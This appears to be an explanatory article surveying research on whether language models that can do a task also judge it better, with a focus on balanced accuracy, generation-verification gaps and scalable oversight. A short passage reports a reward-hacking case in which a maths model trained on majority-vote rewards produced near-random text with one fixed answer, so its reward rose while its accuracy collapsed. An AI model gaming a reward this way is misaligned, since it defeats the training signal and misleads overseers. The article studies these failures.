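# Does performing a task make an AI a better judge of others doing it?

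## What counts as performing a task, and how a judge is scored

AI developers increasingly use one language model to check the work of another. In the simplest arrangement, one model, the performer, writes solutions to maths problems, and a second model, the judge, accepts or rejects each solution. It seems natural to expect a judge that also solves maths problems to judge solutions better, much as people expect a driving examiner to be able to drive.

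*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 15 models, each serving as both performer and judge. Two of its cases give reason to doubt the expectation. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of five different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of which share a colour, and he must draw one of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got 1/3. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, solved the problem itself, got 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

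In the other problem, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even, which is 13/18. The judge Qwen2.5-72B computed 13/18 while reading a self-contradictory solution by Llama-3.1-8B, and rejected that solution. But it accepted GPT-4o's solution, which was tidier but overlooked the case where both people pick 2 and gave 25/36. So Qwen2.5-72B could do the task and still let a wrong answer through. When GPT-4o was the judge, it did the task but was misled by its own mistake.

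### Language models as judges

A language model judge takes a piece of work plus some context, such as the question or a marking scheme, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says developers turned to such judges because the alternatives had serious drawbacks. People judge well, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Fixed rules are fast but brittle. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a program that compares text and so treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

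Developers now use these judges to compare models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal in training, and filter machine-written training data. They also use them to review the work of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Reading the transcript is often not enough to judge an agent, because it may not show whether the agent's code runs. Some judges therefore open files, query databases or rerun programs before deciding. Gathering evidence does not count as performing the task. For example, a judge that reruns a test to check a patch has not written the patch.

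Some judges are off-the-shelf models with a suitable prompt, and others are specially trained to judge. Some look only at the final answer, while others check each step of the reasoning.

Judges matter for AI safety because of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the term. The first, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making good use of limited human supervision during training. The second, from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the supervisor to be any weak evaluator, human or not, which includes language model judges.

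Bodkin and colleagues think there will be too much work for human supervisors to check well before the work becomes too difficult for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Yet as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Four senses of performing

"The judge also performs the task" can mean at least four things:

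- Ability: the judge can do the task, whether or not it does so now.
- Attempt: the judge does this very item before giving its verdict.
- Training: the judge learned by doing the task.
- Authorship: the judge produced the work itself, or shares a model with whoever did.

A performing judge does the task in at least one of these senses. An evaluation-only judge is trained or assigned to assess work, not to produce it. These labels are useful only when the sense is stated, because a judge can easily perform a task in one sense but not in others.

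Ability is a matter of degree, and Zhou and colleagues measure it as a pass rate, the share of 64 tries at a problem that are correct. A judge can be able to solve a problem without attempting it. Qwen2.5-72B computed 13/18 for the primes problem when it read Llama's solution, so it could do the problem. But when it read GPT-4o's solution, it followed that argument and never worked out its own answer.

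An attempt, by contrast, takes only an instruction. The standard prompt in Zhou and colleagues' experiments asks the judge to identify mistakes, and an alternative prompt tells it to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this procedure self-reference, in which the judge answers the question and then uses its answer as the reference for its verdict. In the paper's example, Leo starts with 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and bakes 5 into a pie, which leaves 17. A judge that has worked out 17 can easily reject a performer's answer of 11.

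The judge's own answer may be wrong, though. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own solution to a small programming task, parsing strings that describe durations, before it judged Claude Sonnet 5's solutions. Its parser accepted malformed strings that it should have rejected. The judge also failed three more tries, so it had attempted the task without being able to do it.

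Most off-the-shelf judging software doesn't require the judge to make a real attempt at the task. Gozel reviewed the default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which committing to an answer in advance would make sense. None of them has the judge do it. Nine include an instruction to work the problem out step by step, but the judge can already see the performer's answer.

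Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (most papers write "verifiable rewards") trains a model on problems whose answers a simple program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. Training then makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used this machinery for two different jobs. They rewarded one copy of a model for solving maths problems. They gave another copy a problem together with a solution, and rewarded it for correctly calling the solution right or wrong. The results separate training from ability in both directions:

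- The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on only 0.8% of the problems in a hard 2025 school competition (AIME) after 1,000 steps of training to solve. It had trained by doing and still couldn't do that task.
- The 7-billion-parameter model that trained only to judge averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 38.9% for the copy that trained to solve. It had the ability without the training.

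The experiment doesn't fully separate doing from judging. The judging copy wrote the solutions it learned to judge, although it wasn't rewarded for solving the problems, and both copies started from a general-purpose model that had already learned some mathematics. "Trained by doing" therefore means that a copy was rewarded for solving problems in the stage of training that the experimenters controlled.

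The clearest example of authorship, where a model judges work it produced, comes from software. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 100 programming tasks, then had a second agent, running on the same model, estimate whether each patch was correct. The reviewing agent could read the code but could not run or change anything, so it could not attempt the task in earnest. It also could not rely on being good at the task, since the models solved only 35% (GPT-5.2-Codex), 27% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 22% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the tasks.

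Whether performing helps therefore has a separate answer for each sense of "performing". Even if more able models turn out to be better judges, it wouldn't follow that they should solve each item before judging it, or that they should judge their own work. Anyone putting together an oversight team can choose these properties more or less independently, so it matters which of them improves judging. It also matters whether judging is easier than performing to begin with, which is the idea behind the "generation-verification gap".

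### One answer at a time, or two side by side

A judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences for training, and pointwise judging with uses where the absolute score matters, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students.

The two formats test somewhat different things. A pairwise judge always names a winner, even when both answers are wrong. Its verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, on one benchmark, swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of the verdicts of a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7.

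Lin and colleagues also object that a judge comparing two candidates is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, which mixes solving with judging. This matters directly for judges that also perform the task, so they score one answer at a time. Pairwise results are still useful evidence, but a pairwise accuracy of 70% isn't equivalent to a pointwise accuracy of 70%.

### The reading judge

Researchers need the ground truth, the independently known correct answer to each question, to score a pointwise judge. They can then measure its true positive rate, the share of correct work it accepts, and its true negative rate, the share of incorrect work it rejects.

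A hypothetical judge, called the reading judge, reads each solution and gives a verdict without solving the problem first. Given 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, it accepts 54 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 | 90% (true positive rate) |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% (true negative rate) |
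| All answers | 74 | 26 | 100 | 70% (balanced accuracy) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates: (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. A judge that flips a coin gets 50%, and so does a judge that accepts everything.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the more obvious measure, but it changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. Here it is 74%, from 54 correct acceptances and 20 correct rejections. The same reading judge would score 86% on 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and 54% on 10 right and 90 wrong. Its balanced accuracy is 70% in all three cases.

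Real judges tend to accept work they should reject. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this weakness had little effect on plain accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would score about 91% on plain accuracy there, but 60.5% on balanced accuracy. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors were also wrong answers accepted as correct.

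A judge's errors also distort what it measures. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out by how much. If a performer is right on a share *x* of the questions, the share of its answers that the judge accepts is

accepted share = (true positive rate × *x*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *x*)),

where the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 50% for the reading judge. A performer that is right 60% of the time gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 74% of its answers accepted. A better performer that is right 80% of the time gets 82%. A real gap of 20 points has shrunk to 8, because the judge multiplies every difference by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.4. This multiplier equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, which is Collot and colleagues' main argument for choosing judges by balanced accuracy.

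*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge overrates weak performers and underrates strong ones. For the reading judge, the switch from overrating to underrating comes when a performer is right about 83% of the time.

All these numbers have two limitations. First, the formula assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same whoever the performer is. Jain and colleagues make this assumption in their corrections and call it strong, and Qwen2.5-72B's two verdicts on the primes problem suggest why. Second, balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. A judge with rates of 50% and 90% ties with the reading judge at 70%, but it rejects half of the good work and accepts only 10% of the bad. Most people would prefer that judge for reviewing code that could do damage. Where a study reports both rates, they are more informative than the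 average.

### Judging finished work and forecasting it

Judging finished work differs from forecasting whether work will succeed, because a judge can examine the work. This should be an advantage over a forecaster, which has only the task and whatever it knows about the performer.

Kaddour and colleagues tested both. Their forecasting agents saw a programming task's description and the existing code, and estimated the chance that an agent running on the same model would fix the problem. Their reviewing agents also saw the finished patch. In one case, involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and named the detail most likely to go wrong. The reviewer saw a plausible-looking patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

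Probabilities like these need their own two measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the stated chances match actual frequencies, and the reviewers did badly on it. Those running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. Discrimination is whether successes get higher estimates than failures. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 as a forecaster, before seeing the patch, and 0.58 as a reviewer, after seeing it. The other two models also did slightly better as forecasters, though with 100 tasks none of these differences was statistically significant.

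A judge can score well on one measure without scoring well on the other. A forecaster that answered "35%" for every one of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks would be perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't help find the patches that fail.

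## Is judging a task easier than doing it?

Judging a task is easier than doing it in some cases but not in others. If an answer is easier to check than to find, a judge can get by with less skill than a performer. But some tasks take the same knowledge to judge as to do, so people who can't do them can't judge them either.

### The same-knowledge argument

Set out premise by premise, it runs:

1. Doing a task correctly takes certain knowledge.
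2. Recognising correct work takes the same knowledge.
3. Anyone who can't do the task lacks that knowledge.
4. So anyone who can't do the task can't judge it.

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning defended the second premise in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In grammar, for example, the rules for writing a correct sentence are also the rules for spotting an incorrect one. In one study, 84 students took a grammar test. Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, and had each of them grade five tests that other students had taken. The weak students' grades correlated on average at 0.37 with the real scores, compared with 0.66 for the strong students. The weak students also didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

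Weak performers were therefore worse judges, but their correlation of 0.37 means they could still tell good tests from bad ones to some extent. The study supports the claim that people who do a task badly also judge it badly, but not the stronger claim that people who can't do a task can't judge it. It also doesn't establish that grammar skill made the difference, because the strong students may simply have been more careful graders.

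The third premise is more doubtful, because a performer can fail even when it has the knowledge a judge needs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Their task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes, one valid and one not. On new pairs, it preferred the valid route 99.3% of the time. When they had the same model write routes, it produced no valid ones, even for networks it had seen in training.

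The mathematics explains how this is possible. The model's score for a route depends on how much more probable the route has become since training began:

score = β × ln(probability now / probability before training),

where β is a fixed constant. To judge perfectly, the model only has to score every valid route above every invalid one by some margin δ. Razin and colleagues prove that it can do so even if training multiplies the total probability of valid routes by no more than e^(δ/β). Suppose that factor is 1,000 and the model started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid route. After training the chance is one in a million. The model can now be a perfect judge, and it will still almost never write a valid route.

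This was a pairwise test on an artificial task, and the judge had learned from labelled examples. But one counterexample is enough to show that the fourth line isn't a universal rule.

### The easy-checking argument

The opposite argument goes like this:

1. A performer has to find a correct answer among many possible ones.
2. A judge only has to test the answer in front of it.
3. Testing one answer takes less work than finding a correct one.
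4. So judging is easier than performing.

You can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, while solving it may take an hour of false starts. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand is also tedious, but it is easy to confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. With known methods, the difference in effort between factoring and checking grows quickly as the numbers get longer.

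In these examples, the answer contains everything the judge needs to test it, but many answers don't. If a delivery company claims that a route is the shortest possible, a judge can easily add up its length, but confirming that no shorter route exists can mean searching for one. Likewise, a historical date contains no evidence that it is correct.

Arguments can be just as hard to check. In the primes problem from the previous section, GPT-4o's solution overlooked the case where both people pick 2, but every step it did write down could look fine. To notice the missing case, a judge has to list the cases itself, and by then it has solved most of the problem.

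The third premise also assumes a competent checker, and a language model may not be one, even for sudoku. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on four-by-four sudokus. The models wrote many solutions to each puzzle and then judged them, and the researchers kept those that scored well. Qwen2-72B got 8.8% right in a single try, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. For the three smaller Qwen2 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, filtering made practically no difference. Song and colleagues suspect that these models had seen many examples of maths being checked in training, but few of sudoku.

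A 1-billion-parameter model trained to judge routes did very well, while a 7-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to judge tiny sudokus failed. How easy a task is to check in theory doesn't determine how well a particular model will check it.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between a model's performance in the two roles, but they measure it in several ways. The version used here comes from Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* A model writes *n* answers to each question, and some procedure picks one of them. Then

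gap = (share of questions where the picked answer is correct) − (share correct in a single try).

If a model gets 40% right in one try and 60% right after choosing among eight of its own answers, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The gap is limited because choosing helps only if at least one of the answers is correct. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of success on every question. Then at least one of eight independent tries is correct 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸), and a perfect judge would have a gap of 58 points. If the model instead always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the others, it still gets 40% in one try, but even a perfect judge would have a gap of zero.

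Song and colleagues define the gap by filtering instead of picking. It is the accuracy of the answers the judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, the reading judge from the previous section accepted 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 60% of all 100. If all 100 were attempts at the same question, its gap would be 13 points.

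A little algebra shows how low a bar this is. If a share *x* of the answers is right, then

accuracy after filtering = (true positive rate × *x*) / (true positive rate × *x* + false positive rate × (1 − *x*)).

This is greater than *x* whenever the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate, which is the same as balanced accuracy being above 50%. A positive gap in this sense means only that the judge does better than a coin flip on the model's own answers, not that the model judges more questions correctly than it solves.

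### A gap without a judge

Under the picking definition, a gap may not involve any judging. Suppose a model tries the problem about Leo's apples eight times. Three tries give the correct answer, 17, and the others give 7, 11, 12, 22 and 27. A program that picks the most common answer will pick 17 without assessing any of the solutions. Majority voting works here because the correct answers agree while the wrong ones vary, and this alone could raise a model's score from 40% to 60%. Shafayat and colleagues found gaps of this kind on three sets of competition problems.

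A model's answers can also agree with each other without being correct. Shafayat and colleagues trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by rewarding each answer that matched the majority of its 32 answers to the same problem. At first this worked about as well as training on the known answers. But on a large set of hard problems, test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem, so its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost all wrong.

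A test of whether a model is good at judging should therefore compare its picks with the majority vote, not only with a single try. This is less of a concern for the sudoku filtering results, because the model scored each solution separately.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model judges poorly, either. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, accuracy rose and the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models learned from one another's answers. Their accuracy on maths problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the average gap fell by 26–40%. In both studies, the gap narrowed at least partly because the models got better at the task.

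### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Judging an answer to a factual question seems no easier than answering it. A model needs to know who won a race both to name the winner and to judge someone else's answer. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The smaller models gained no more.

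In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that whether judging an answer is easier than producing it depends on how often a model has seen the fact. They made up 150 facts, such as an invented drug curing an invented disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight models from four families on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could produce the answer, and whether it could accept the correct answer and reject a wrong one.

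All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, their accuracy was well above chance at judging but close to zero at production. Production usually caught up with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while judging declined much less.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise a fact without being able to recall it. However, in another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers with new ones and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answers, but as judges they accepted both the new and the old. None of the training sentences had indicated that the old answers were now wrong. Such a judge would pass outdated work, even though it would give the current answer itself.

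Outsiders can't control how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used public data with different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. Models could often neither produce nor judge the most obscure facts, and could do both for the best-known ones. For facts in between, they were better at judging than producing. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

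The averages over all three kinds of data need more careful interpretation, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck but practically can't do so with an open question about a share price. The last column of the table shows how accurate a model's judgments would be if it judged every fact it could produce correctly and guessed at random on the rest.

| Model | Facts produced | Facts judged correctly | Expected with coin flips |
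|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

The last two columns are within two points of each other for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which has the largest raw gap in the table (39 points) and judges worse than a coin flip would. On average, then, these figures don't show any recognition beyond recall. The evidence for such recognition comes from the invented facts and from the middle range of coverage. On the 2013 basketball games, for example, GPT-5.4 got 84%, while coin flips would have given it 75%.

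The same arithmetic helps to reconcile the two studies. A model that judges only what it can produce, and guesses otherwise, has a large raw gap but gains nothing from filtering its own answers. Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation for the missing gap on trivia, which is that the models had seen those facts often enough to become as good at producing answers as at judging them. That can't fully explain it, because the best model got only 41% right. Perhaps few of the trivia facts fell in the middle range. The wrong answers also differed between the studies, since a model filtering its own work has to reject mistakes it found plausible enough to make.

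### When producing goes better than judging

Several studies of older models report that the models were better at doing tasks than at judging them, the reverse of the usual gap. The strength of the evidence varies between studies.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models answer each question several times, then compared the answer each model chose as its best with a random pick from the same answers. The questions covered maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, choosing brought no statistically significant gain. Some models did worse than random: on trivia, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 37.1% with random picks and 20.2% with its own choices. The scoring may explain part of such drops, because an unreadable choice counted as the worst answer available. The strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, mostly had small gains.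 Choosing worked much better when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with more obviously wrong ones, such as numbers 100 times too large, so the models could judge answers but had trouble spotting their own mistakes.

Judging other models' answers isn't necessarily easier. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, had three models answer 905 trivia questions and then judge answers by other models:

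- GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and judged 80% correctly.
- GPT-3.5 answered 79% correctly and judged 62% correctly.
- PaLM-2 went the other way, with 66% and 70%.

These pairs of percentages can't be compared directly, because judging accuracy depends on whose answers the judge sees. A judge that accepted everything GPT-4 wrote would have been right 88% of the time, which is better than GPT-3.5 (78%) and PaLM-2 (79%) scored when judging GPT-4's answers. Most of the shortfall came from judging Vicuna-13B, a weak model that got only 46% right.

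The results on questions that a judge had itself answered correctly are more telling. By Oh and colleagues' counts, GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of the right answers to these questions but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. PaLM-2 accepted 91% and rejected 16%. GPT-4 was much more even, at 79% and 80%. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 could answer a question correctly and still accept most wrong answers to it, much as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes problem, so being able to do a task doesn't always make a model able to judge it.

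West, Lu and colleagues (2023) are often cited for the same conclusion, but their claim in *The Generative AI Paradox* is about how models compare with people. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two versions of 13 sets of language tasks, one that required writing a response and one that required choosing the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing and lost to them at choosing. We would therefore expect people who write as well as GPT-4 to choose better than it does, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 chooses worse than it writes. Those two scores would be hard to compare anyway, because many different responses can count as well written but only one on the list is correct.

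The difficulty of the wrong options mattered here too. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options were off-topic, but 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. Human accuracy stayed high in both cases. How well a model can judge therefore depends on which mistakes it has to catch.

### One model in two roles

Even if all these measurements were beyond dispute, they wouldn't show whether a performing judge is better than an evaluation-only judge. The gap measures how much a model gains by judging its own answers, without comparing it with a different judge on those answers.

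A model with a larger gap can even be the worse judge. Take two hypothetical models and the filtering definition:

| | Right in one try | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Right after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 57% | 17 points |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 96% | 6 points |

Model A has the larger gap because it has more mistakes to remove, but Model B is better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because each model judged its own answers, and a strong performer's few mistakes may be harder to spot.

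A positive gap isn't evidence for evaluation-only judges either. The model judging the answers also wrote them, so it is a performing judge by authorship. Razin and colleagues' route-judging model is closer to an evaluation-only judge, and its results show that such a judge can be excellent at one task. But they didn't compare it with a model that could find the routes. To learn which kind of judge is better, researchers have to give different judges the same answers and check whether those that are better at the task make fewer judging mistakes.

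## Do models that are better at a task judge it better?

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with the 15 models that attempted the problems about coloured balls and primes. Overall, the models that solved more problems were better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. But it was much weaker on hard problems, and nearly all the judges had trouble with the mistakes of strong performers.

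### Fifteen models judging one another

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They worked on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions testing college-level knowledge, and 901 reasoning problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements.

Solving ability is again a model's pass rate over 64 tries, and a problem's easiness is its average pass rate across all 15 models. Each model then judged eight of every performer's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer.

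Judges accepted more of the right answers as the problems got easier, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. This is probably because judges often work out their own answer while reading, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls. On a hard problem that answer is more likely to be wrong, and the judge then rejects a right answer for not matching it. Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's verdicts for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, so they are a major cause but probably not the only one.

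The share of wrong answers a judge caught depended mostly on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every performer had made at least one mistake, so the gap isn't due to strong performers failing only on harder problems. Weak performers contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer. Strong performers made fewer of these obvious errors, and their wrong solutions could be coherent throughout, like the one that overlooked the case where both people pick 2.

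When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter strong performers' answers, GPT-4o wasn't much better than the small Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points.

### Hard, medium and easy problems

Zhou and colleagues then compared solving ability with balanced accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. The examples below come from maths.

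On hard problems, where 20–30% of all attempts succeed, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Zhou and colleagues think that a judge has to reach a threshold of solving ability before it can judge such problems reliably, and that none of their models had reached it.

On medium problems, where 40–50% of attempts succeed, the relationship between solving and judging was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and judged with 75% balanced accuracy, while a model that solved about 50% judged with 70%. So 30 extra points of solving went with only 5 extra points of judging. At that rate, the 20-point difference in solving on the hard problems would go with a difference of only about 3 points in judging, which would be easy to miss on a graph. The contrast between hard and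 medium problems may therefore be less sharp than it appears.

On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer helped predict how well a model judged, because almost all the models could solve them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. Something other than solving ability must explain the difference, perhaps the ability to spot subtle errors in an argument the model didn't write.

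Some judges did worse than a coin flip on hard reasoning problems. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%. With ten options, the same judge would reject eight out of nine wrong answers and score about 44%, much closer to the 50% expected from a coin flip.

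Models that solve more problems also tend to be larger or newer, and either could improve judging directly, so these results don't prove that solving ability makes a model a better judge. Comparing questions within a single model, as Lin and colleagues also did, avoids this problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), for example, a judge was 15.5 points less accurate on queries where it couldn't improve a flawed response without a user's feedback. But those queries may have been harder in every respect.

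### The same order in both roles

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found a similar link with pairwise judging in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a pair if they contradicted themselves. Four models also answered the questions themselves.

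| | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

Overall, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, but within a subject, solving ability predicts judging ability less well. In maths, GPT-4o was the best judge but only the third-best solver. In coding, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the problems but judged only 26% of the pairs correctly. Judges saw each pair twice and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%, and Gemini did little better than that on problems it could often solve. There were only 56 pairs in maths and 42 in coding, though, and the judges were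 told to write their own answer first, so they were also attempting the task.

Tan and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to score one answer at a time. One with only 8 billion parameters got 62%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a reward model scores each answer separately and so can't contradict itself when the order changes. Guessing would get it 50%, compared with 25% for a judge that has to pick the right answer in both orders. A fairer test of training is another judge of the same size, which Skywork had trained to compare answers. It got 53% on the same two-order test as Claude, compared with 41% for the standard Llama model of that size. Training can evidently make a model a better judge, although Tan and colleagues didn't check whether this training also made it better at solving the problems.

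### Repetitions with models of 2026

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how closely performing and judging are related in newer models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* covers 12 fast decision models. Their average accuracy on JudgeBench and two other judging tests had a correlation of 0.96 with their scores on a general leaderboard that includes no judging tasks. For the Kev family, the leaderboard lists some later versions than the ones tested as judges. Without the three Kev models, the correlation was 0.89.

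In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models wrote mathematical proofs and judged other proofs for the same 31 problems. Skill at writing proofs hardly predicted overall skill at judging them (rank correlation 0.21), but it did predict how many invalid proofs a model rejected (0.78). The overall correlation is low because strong and weak proof writers tended to make opposite mistakes as judges, which left them with similar overall scores. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, was good at writing proofs and at catching bad ones, but it also rejected many valid proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse at writing proofs and accepted too many invalid ones.

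Older judges mostly accepted too much, so excessive strictness is new. It also appears in *VerifierBench* (2026), where 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. The programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid work but accepted only 21–70% of the valid work. This may be partly a different problem, because writing a checking program isn't the same as giving a verdict. Still, both rates matter when choosing a current model as a judge, because a very able model may tend to reject good work.

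Differences between judges matter much less when the judges have an answer key. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mark puzzle solutions against reference answers. Changing the judge changed each performer's score by at most 1.6 points.

No one seems to have repeated the breakdown by difficulty with models from 2026. Zhou and colleagues did check their first two findings on the larger Qwen3-235B and on two models that reason at length before answering. They again found that right answers were easier to recognise on easy problems and that strong performers' mistakes were harder to catch. But they didn't repeat the comparison of solving and judging, so the evidence for the flat stretch on hard problems comes only from the original 15 models.

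### Judging what is safe

Judging safety is the clearest exception to the general pattern. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge whether users' requests were safe, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. They also looked at the ten general-purpose models' scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and safe behavior, and concluded that a model's capabilities don't indicate how well it judges.

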